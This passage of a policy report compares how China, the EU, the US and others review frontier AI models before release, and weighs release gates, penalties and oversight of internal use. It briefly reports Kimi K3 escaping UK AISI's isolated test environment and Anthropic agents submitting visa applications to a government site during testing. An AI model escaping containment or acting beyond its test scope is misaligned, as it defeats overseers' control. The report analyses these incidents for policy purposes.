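Mythos Preview came close to this situation in the spring, although Anthropic had restricted it almost everywhere, and for security reasons. The Commission can now threaten to fine a developer that refuses access to a model it sells in Europe, but it may have to request access without that threat, as it did in May, if the model stays outside the EU market.

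## China's clearance of generative AI before public launch

Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services to pass a government review before the public can use them, whereas developers can launch a model in the European Union without the Commission's permission. The Chinese review mainly checks whether a model's answers are politically and legally acceptable. It barely covers the dangers that prompted the American and European rules, such as hacking, weapons and loss of control.

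### Who has to file

China's clearance requirement comes from the *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the Chinese internet, issued the measures with six other government bodies. The measures apply to services that generate text, pictures, audio, video or other content for the public in China.

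Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reports that, in practice, this covers ordinary chatbots and image generators. Bit Wise, who wrote it under a pseudonym for the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024.

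A company that offers the public its own model, or runs an unfiled open model on its own servers, generally has to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model usually only has to register it with the CAC's local office, which is easier. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？* warns that retraining a filed model can mean the app has to go through filing instead, and that no public rule specifies how much retraining triggers this requirement.

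By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing and 955 apps or features had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2024, the figures were 302 and 105, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. Foreign companies must file too. Apple did so for Apple Intelligence in July 2026, according to Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China*.

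### What the developer tests

Developers prepare for the review using a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it, as did universities and state bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

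| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | None | 4,000 items for each type of data | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
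| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The last test stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. Its questions must cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, among other subjects. The model must answer these questions, but it loses marks in the general test if its answers harm the national image.

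Developers also need a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which they update weekly. They update the question banks monthly. They may not train on any source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy".

The 90% pass rate is an average across risks, so a model can reach it while failing every question on one of them. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions contains 50 on inciting separatism, the minimum for that risk. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model that got all 25 wrong and everything else right would score 97.5% and pass this test. The refusal test might expose the problem, but it covers only the political and discrimination risks, so a model could do equally badly on privacy and still pass both tests.

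*China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's guide to the 2024 draft, explains that the standard doesn't require testers to try to trick the model. Developers may hire an outside firm to run the tests, but industry insiders said almost none did.

### What the regulators test

The developer submits its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and a report on its own security assessment. It also sets up test accounts so the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China can try the model before launch. If officials object to the answers, the developer retrains the model and the officials test it again.

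Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who observed that many companies only had to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. China has two procedures with similar names, which may explain some of the disagreement. The older one, which began with recommendation algorithms in 2022, lets a company file up to ten working days after launch and is largely a formality. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed described the newer one, for generative AI, as much harder, with repeated government tests. Sheehan's description therefore seems more accurate for a public chatbot.

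Officials can also ask for more than the standard specifies, because it is only a recommendation. NetEase, which sells compliance services and benefits from making the process sound difficult, said provincial offices often demanded higher scores. It advised developers to write 5,000 to 10,000 test questions and aim for a refusal rate of at least 97%.

Nobody outside the process knows exactly what officials test. ChinaTalk reported that some lawyers believed the CAC had outsourced the work to other organisations, and that sources disagreed about whether provincial offices ran their own tests or just forwarded documents to Beijing. These accounts date from 2024, when the procedure was changing every few months.

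### Frontier risks

A model that can break into well-defended networks could pass every test in the table, because the standard grades what a model writes in answer to set questions. None of the 31 risks is the ability to carry out a cyberattack, help make a biological weapon or escape human control. Some dangerous answers might count as promoting terrorism or endangering national security, but that wouldn't show how capable the model was. The standard also requires developers to check a model for hidden backdoors and keep its training and public systems separate, which are useful security measures but don't measure dangerous abilities.

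A technical document from February 2024 told developers to pay attention to whether a model could deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it didn't explain how to test for any of this. According to Bit Wise, the draft national standard dropped the passage three months later. The final list of risks doesn't restore it.

Other Chinese policies have moved in the opposite direction. The government's voluntary safety frameworks of September 2024 and September 2025 discuss loss of human control over AI, according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) and in The Standard. A May 2026 policy on AI agents requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard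 for agents. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned about frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems.

A 2025 Chinese rule gives most network operators four hours to report larger cybersecurity incidents to provincial regulators, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. California allows 15 days for most of the incidents its law covers. Under a Chinese guide from the same year, AI providers should report serious incidents immediately, but its examples of such incidents include gross violations of socialist core values as well as large data leaks.

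It is unclear how much of China's policy on loss of control will be reflected in the review before launch. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) described a new state-led benchmark, but the concerns it was meant to address included data leaks and false answers. In November, *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (AiSeek, 2026), a news aggregator's summary, described plans for standards that would cover AI from development onwards, with no timetable. For now, China's policies address loss of control more fully than its published tests do.

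Researchers said that in August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 got out of the isolated environment in which UK AISI was testing it. The Kimi family was already in the Chinese register, but a good score on the standard's questions would have given no warning of this behaviour.

### What falls outside the review

The measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A developer can therefore use an unreleased model to write code or build its successor without filing. *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 filings, lists military research and services offered only abroad as further gaps. Ethics rules might eventually cover some research, since a draft from August 2025 proposed expert review of certain projects, including highly autonomous decision systems.

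The handling of updates is a larger gap. Qian found that the register usually has one entry for a family of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and its much more capable reasoning model R1 share an entry. Under the standard, developers are supposed to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, but they seldom file again. The American AI Security Act would require a new review. In China, a company could file a modest chatbot and replace it a year later with a model that can find unknown software flaws, without necessarily going through another full review.

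The measures regulate services, so publishing a model's weights also seems to fall outside them, though they don't appear to explicitly exempt it. Anyone in China who uses those weights to run a public service has to file, but someone who downloads them abroad or runs them privately doesn't.

Export controls may soon cover some of these cases. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed adding AI models and other technologies to China's export control list, and immediately required companies to register certain transfers in advance, including selling a technology abroad or licensing it to foreigners. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that it is still unclear what counts as exporting a model. If publishing weights under an open licence counted, officials could stop a release that the CAC never reviews.

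### Has the review slowed developers?

Qian estimates that the process typically takes two to five months for a new model and two to three for a product built on an existing one, with wide variation. The developer has to finish the model before submitting it, so the review can't run alongside training.

The industry has still grown quickly. China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, 141.7% more than a year earlier, and over 6,000 AI companies (Zhang, 2026, *China's generative AI users hit 602 million in 2025*). It had more than 700 million users by the end of June 2026 (ABC Color, 2026, *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país*). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that DeepSeek-R1 had put Chinese models "squarely at the global frontier".

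The number of filings quadrupled in 22 months, but some of those made since April 2026 may have come from companies whose services were already running, which makes the increase weaker evidence of growth. That month the CAC began a crackdown that made unfiled models one of its first priorities. According to Mondaq, officials took action against more than 14,000 AI products for various violations.

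A government can evidently make companies wait for approval without stopping a large AI industry from developing, though nobody knows how fast the industry would have grown without the review. The gap for updates probably explains much of why the delay looks bearable. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, could release one version after another in 2025 because they didn't have to wait for approval each time. At OpenAI's pace in 2026, a review of up to five months for every version would have been far more disruptive. China's experience therefore can't show that a country could review each new frontier model so slowly with little disruption.

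The delay mainly affects newcomers, which are not yet in the register. ChinaTalk suggested that some companies might focus on business customers or launch abroad while they waited. It also reported that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings in 2024 and was considering limiting thorough reviews to riskier models.

### Censorship and discretion

The Cato Institute fears that an American official could block a model because of its opinions. In China, checking a model's opinions is a central purpose of the review. Political risks have some of the highest minimums for test questions and the most keywords, and monthly updates let developers keep up with changes in what the authorities want censored. A chatbot could fail for giving an accurate account of an event the government wants forgotten instead of the official version.

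Someone who objects to this could still want a government to test whether models could help with hacking or weapons before release, since the same procedure would work with different questions and early access would be useful for both. But the Chinese case should worry anyone who assumes that officials would use that access only for safety. The measures require a security assessment and a filing based on whether a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, rather than whether it could be used for hacking, and the standard's drafters removed the frontier risks while keeping the political ones.

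Companies can also cheat when they test themselves. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that they could train on forbidden data and hide it from regulators. The American research centre CSET, in a note to its translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard, questioned whether the stricter requirements were enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how fast they update their models. Officials' tests can catch bad answers but are unlikely to reveal where the training data came from.

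The CAC's public list includes only services that have completed the filing. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models, about 45% of which had completed it, but some of the others were research projects that may never have applied. One lawyer told ChinaTalk that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again. But a company could spend months revising and reapplying without receiving a formal refusal, and would then presumably have no decision to appeal.

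## The design choices compared

The table compares eleven ways of checking a frontier model, using the seven questions from the first section. Two of the eleven are bills that Congress has not passed.

| Arrangement | Which models | What the reviewer sees | Who reviews, who pays | Who decides | If the review runs late | Penalty for going ahead | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
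| Developer's own framework | The developer's choice | Everything | Its own staff | The developer | The developer's choice | None | Whatever it publishes |
| US and British testing agreements | Those that signatories offer | The model, often without safeguards | CAISSI and UK AISI, at public expense | The developer | Release goes ahead | None | British results, few American ones |
| US framework of June 2026 | Strong hackers, above a secret threshold | The model, for up to 30 days | Security agencies, at public expense | Officially the developer | Release goes ahead | None in the order | Nothing |
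| Fable and Mythos suspension | Two named models | No formal review | Commerce Department, at public expense | The Commerce Secretary | Models stay off | Criminal charges | No evidence or criteria |
| White House Accord | Signatories' models | The company's controls | An auditor the company picks and presumably pays | The developer | Release goes ahead | None | Whatever the company publishes |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic's, including unreleased ones | Roughly what its risk staff see | METR, unpaid | Anthropic | Release goes ahead | Public criticism | METR's findings, minus redactions |
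| State laws | Above 10^26 operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Mostly the company's own reports | The company, plus a hired auditor in Illinois | The developer | Release goes ahead | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeats in two states | Frameworks and launch reports |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Regulators would define them | The model and its test records | The NSA, at public expense | The NSA | Release goes ahead after 30 or 60 days | Unclear | Unclear |
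| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The largest developers' models, or any in an emergency | The company's models and safeguards | A licensed evaluator the company picks and pays | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Release goes ahead | Up to $10 million a day, or prison | Unclear |
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 operations, or by designation | Reports, and the model on request | The AI Office, at public expense | The developer, unless the Commission steps in | Release goes ahead | Usually up to 3% of turnover | A list of covered models |
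| Chinese clearance | Public services that could sway opinion | Documents and the model's answers | The developer, then the internet regulator | The regulator | Launch waits | Action against unfiled services | A list of cleared services |

### A veto needs staff behind it

Eight of the eleven arrangements, including both bills, let a release go ahead if the review runs late. Even the NSA's power to impose conditions under the American AI Security Act would have little effect if the agency often missed its deadline.

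Whether an agency's silence counts as approval or refusal matters more when the agency is short of staff. If it receives two models a month but has enough people to review only one, half the models go out without a decision when silence means approval. When silence means refusal, 12 models are waiting after a year, and the newest of them will wait about another year.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a stricter default, under which development or deployment would stop during any dispute about whether a safeguard is good enough. This removes the developer's incentive to stall. But an examiner could hold up a model just by staying unconvinced, and the blueprint sets no deadline for settling these disputes.

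The group sees no healthy market in private verifiers yet, so it proposes that the government do all the examining at first. CAISSI probably could not do that on $10 million a year.

### Access, pay and the power to block

Of the outside reviewers in the table, METR probably sees the most, but it can't stop a release. It may get that access partly because it lacks that power. A company is more willing to let a reviewer read its internal messages if the worst outcome is an embarrassing report. If the reviewer could halt a launch, the company's lawyers would want to see those messages first.

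A veto could leave a reviewer knowing less unless the law also gives it a right to the evidence. The FAA could refuse to certify the 737 MAX, but that power did little good while Boeing's staff withheld the worst test result. The Commission formally has both a veto and a right to the evidence. In June the Commerce Department used its power to block after reading another company's report.

Payment also matters more when a bad review could block a launch, because the developer then has a stronger reason to look for a lenient reviewer. The Gujarat experiment suggests how to weaken that incentive, and Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a similar approach. Under its proposal, developers would pay their verifiers through a regulator-run fund, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from any one developer.

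Under the blueprint, if enough good verifiers eventually existed, each developer would choose one for each type of risk and the government would assign another. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. A lenient verifier would know that another verifier, which it hadn't picked, was examining the same company. Since honest teams can also disagree, a verifier would risk its accreditation only by acting in bad faith.

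It also ties the verifiers' legal protection to how much depends on them. They could have some protection from lawsuits while government examiners checked the same things, but would lose it as their work became the main safeguard. The FRONTIER Act would give its evaluators broad immunity even though it relies on them heavily.

### Penalties that companies would notice

A fine gives a company little reason to delay a release if paying it costs less than the delay, as it probably would in California. Criminal charges are a stronger threat, but they can also lead a company to withdraw a model from people the government didn't target, as happened with the Fable order. Severe penalties are safer when the rule is clear enough for a company to know exactly what it must do.

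Governments can also refuse to buy from a company. In May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the administration to withhold contracts from developers that failed a security review, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. The review would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI.

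This would be easier to set up than a licensing system, since the government already decides whom it buys from, but it would work only on companies that want to sell to the government. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* notes that the Pentagon had banned Anthropic that February. Anthropic therefore had less government business to lose, and a developer that publishes its weights and sells nothing to the government would have none.

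*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a different combination in September. Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws, and give the government power to block unsafe models. A duty of care could make up for a weak default rule. If officials missed their deadline and the developer launched with a flaw it knew about, the launch might be allowed, but the developer could still be liable for the damage. The threat of liability would deter a wealthy company more than a start-up that a large judgment would bankrupt.

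### What publication can do

Publishing test results can put pressure on a company even if nobody can block its product. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) makes a comparison with cars. A federal agency crashes them into walls, publishes the results and sets safety standards. American carmakers don't need approval before they sell a new model, but they know buyers can compare the results.

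This would work less well for AI, because a car's buyer is also the person who gets hurt if it crashes. A company that buys a frontier model to write software may not care whether the same model could help a stranger attack a hospital. Some buyers might prefer such a model, because its skill at finding security flaws is useful to them. Publication therefore has to reach people who can do something about the danger, such as network defenders, insurers and legislators.

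Secrecy can also turn advice into control, because a company that doesn't know what triggers a review, or what counts as failing one, can't easily tell a request from an order. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, distinguishes a governance process, with published thresholds and fixed timelines, from discretion that depends on relationships and often politics. She points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. AI rules could likewise use a public threshold for computing power or capability, though computing power predicts what a model can do less reliably than key length predicts the strength of encryption.

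### When a gate is worth its cost

A simple test is whether the harm a gate can be expected to prevent exceeds the cost it imposes:

q × s × H > D + (1 − q) × f × B

In this formula, q is the chance that a model has a dangerous flaw after the developer's own checks, s is the chance that the review catches the flaw and averts the harm, and H is the loss from that harm. On the other side, D is the loss from the delay, f is the chance that the review wrongly blocks a safe model, and B is the loss from a wrongful block.

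The following figures are invented. Suppose q is 2%, s is 50% and H is $10 billion. The expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $100 million per model. If the delay costs $50 million, the false-alarm rate is 5% and a wrongful block costs $500 million, the expected cost is $50 million + 0.98 × 0.05 × $500 million, or $74.5 million, so the gate is worth having. If the review averts the harm only 25% of the time, the benefit falls to $50 million, which is less than the cost. The gate breaks even when s is about 37%.

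With the same numbers, 20 of 1,000 models would be dangerous, and the gate would stop ten of them. It would also wrongly block 49 safe models, almost five for each dangerous one it stopped. The gate would still pass the test, because releasing a dangerous model does 20 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. But officials would look wrong most of the times they blocked a model, which would make the gate hard to defend politically.

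It is easy to overestimate s, because the reviewer has to find the flaw, somebody has to act on the finding, and the action has to prevent the harm. If each of these happens 80% of the time, s is about 51%. At 63% each, it is only 25%. Better access improves the chance of finding the flaw, while the default rule and the sanction affect whether anything happens afterwards. Even an excellent testing team therefore prevents little harm if the decision-maker nearly always lets the release proceed.

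Testing without a veto would be worthwhile with s at only 2.5% if it ran alongside the company's own preparations and the delay cost $5 million. Adding a veto would raise the cost by $69.5 million in this example, so it would have to raise s by about 35 percentage points to be worthwhile. It might do that if companies usually ignored the testers, but it would add much less if they usually fixed what the testers found.

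### What the formula leaves out

The biggest problem is H. If the worst case costs $1 trillion instead of $10 billion, the original gate passes even when only about one model in 6,700 is dangerous. People can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same formula, depending on whether they fear a catastrophe. Nobody has a reliable estimate of q for such a rare event, and a single figure for H doesn't show whether people could repair the damage.

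A gate can also change how developers behave. A company that expects a strict review may fix a flaw before submitting its model, and the formula does not count that benefit. But a company might also test less carefully if it assumed the government would catch its mistakes.

The formula overstates the gate's value in other ways. It leaves out the benefits lost when officials correctly block a useful model, and the risk that an official uses the power to punish a critic. It also counts blocked harm as prevented, although an open model may give attackers similar abilities a few months later. If so, the gate mostly delays the harm, and the value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it.

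It also matters who is harmed. A delay mostly hurts the developer and its customers, while an attack may hurt people who never used the model. Those people didn't agree to take the risk, so a gate could seem fair to them even if it fails the test.

### Harm that comes before release

A release gate has an s of zero for harm that happens before release. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test of a model that customers couldn't use yet. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during other tests between May and August 2026. The unfinished applications were only a nuisance, but they show how a model under test can reach a government system. Jay Clayton cited the case when explaining why his Super Intelligence Force was considering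 compulsory incident reports.

Companies may also take risks with their own systems that they wouldn't allow a customer to take. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the topics of Anthropic's August report, which include an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

A company's most capable model may be one it hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found unreleased models drove the recent acceleration of Anthropic's research. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. Staff who used the best one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the gain they had reported with Mythos 5. The true figure may be much lower, but a government that saw only released models would still miss the ones that sped up this research.

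*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that governments can see little of companies' internal models, even though these often have different settings from public ones, hold privileged access and do high-stakes work. It compares AI with medicine, where drug companies must send the Food and Drug Administration their trial plans and results before and during testing. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use at all.

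The comparison with drug trials is useful, but it makes regulating AI look easier than it is. A drug trial has a starting date and a written plan, whereas an AI company's staff may try several versions of a model in a week. Requiring approval for each version would stop ordinary research. A closer equivalent would require approval only when a company first gives a much more capable model broad access to its systems.

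A separate check at release is also worth keeping. Internal users are fewer, the company knows who they are, and it can usually switch the model off. After release, criminals and hostile governments might use the model too. A check before internal use is therefore better suited to the danger of losing control of a model, while a check before release is better suited to misuse by strangers.

### Updates and open weights

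Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends choosing developers for review instead of individual models, because a system's abilities also depend on computing power and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. If a developer improves the scaffolding, a model that passed its review in March could be much better at hacking by June.

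METR's spring pilot worked this way, with an assessment period that ran from 16 February to 16 March regardless of launches. Under a fixed schedule, a model finished on 17 March might go unexamined until the next round. Regulators could partly address this by requiring companies to report any large gain in capability between reviews. They would have to set the threshold for "large" fairly high, or reports would pile up just as models waiting for review do.

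The launch date matters far more for open-weight models, because copying can't be prevented after release. But a national release gate doesn't cover models that developers publish in other countries. Chinese models held the top four places by usage over 30 days on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that draws on Reuters. The developer of the coding tool Cursor built one of its models on the Chinese model Kimi.

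The US government has instead focused on the users of Chinese models. In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, and officials have discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. These measures may reduce dependence on China, but they won't stop a criminal who has a copy of the weights. Giving defenders early access to closed models with similar abilities would help more against that danger. UK AISI's tests suggest this would give them a head start of a few months.

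### Proposals to oversee internal use

In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The group's August blueprint had already set out one way to do this, which would apply to developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

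Each developer would file a confidential report every quarter on how far it had automated its research, and another within four business days of discovering a major change. The reports would include how much computing power AI used while working autonomously and what share of that work a person had checked. Developers would also have to show that reviewers had enough time and information to judge the work. Review by someone who approves hundreds of changes an hour would not meet this requirement.

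The companies say they want something similar. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls for a legal duty to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up AI development. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and where computing power goes. These proposals would let outsiders compare companies only if all the companies used the same definitions, and each has a reason to prefer definitions that make it look cautious.

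Some of the companies' own employees want the government to do more than collect figures. In July over 1,300 of them called on it to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*

The blueprint would also allow emergency orders against development and internal use. An order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Under this rule, the Commerce Department would have had three days to go to court over the Fable order. If it had done so, the order would have stayed in force while the court considered it, but only for a fixed period. The blueprint does not specify how long. The government would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent.

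Such an order would be harder to use against a training run, because there may be no finished model to test and little evidence that harm is imminent. The quarterly filings could give officials some warning, and the blueprint encourages honesty by promising not to penalize developers for a truthful disclosure alone. But most of the filings would stay secret, and the public would get summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight. Outsiders would have to trust the government's reading of the filings, much as they now have to trust METR's account of the evidence Anthropic redacted.
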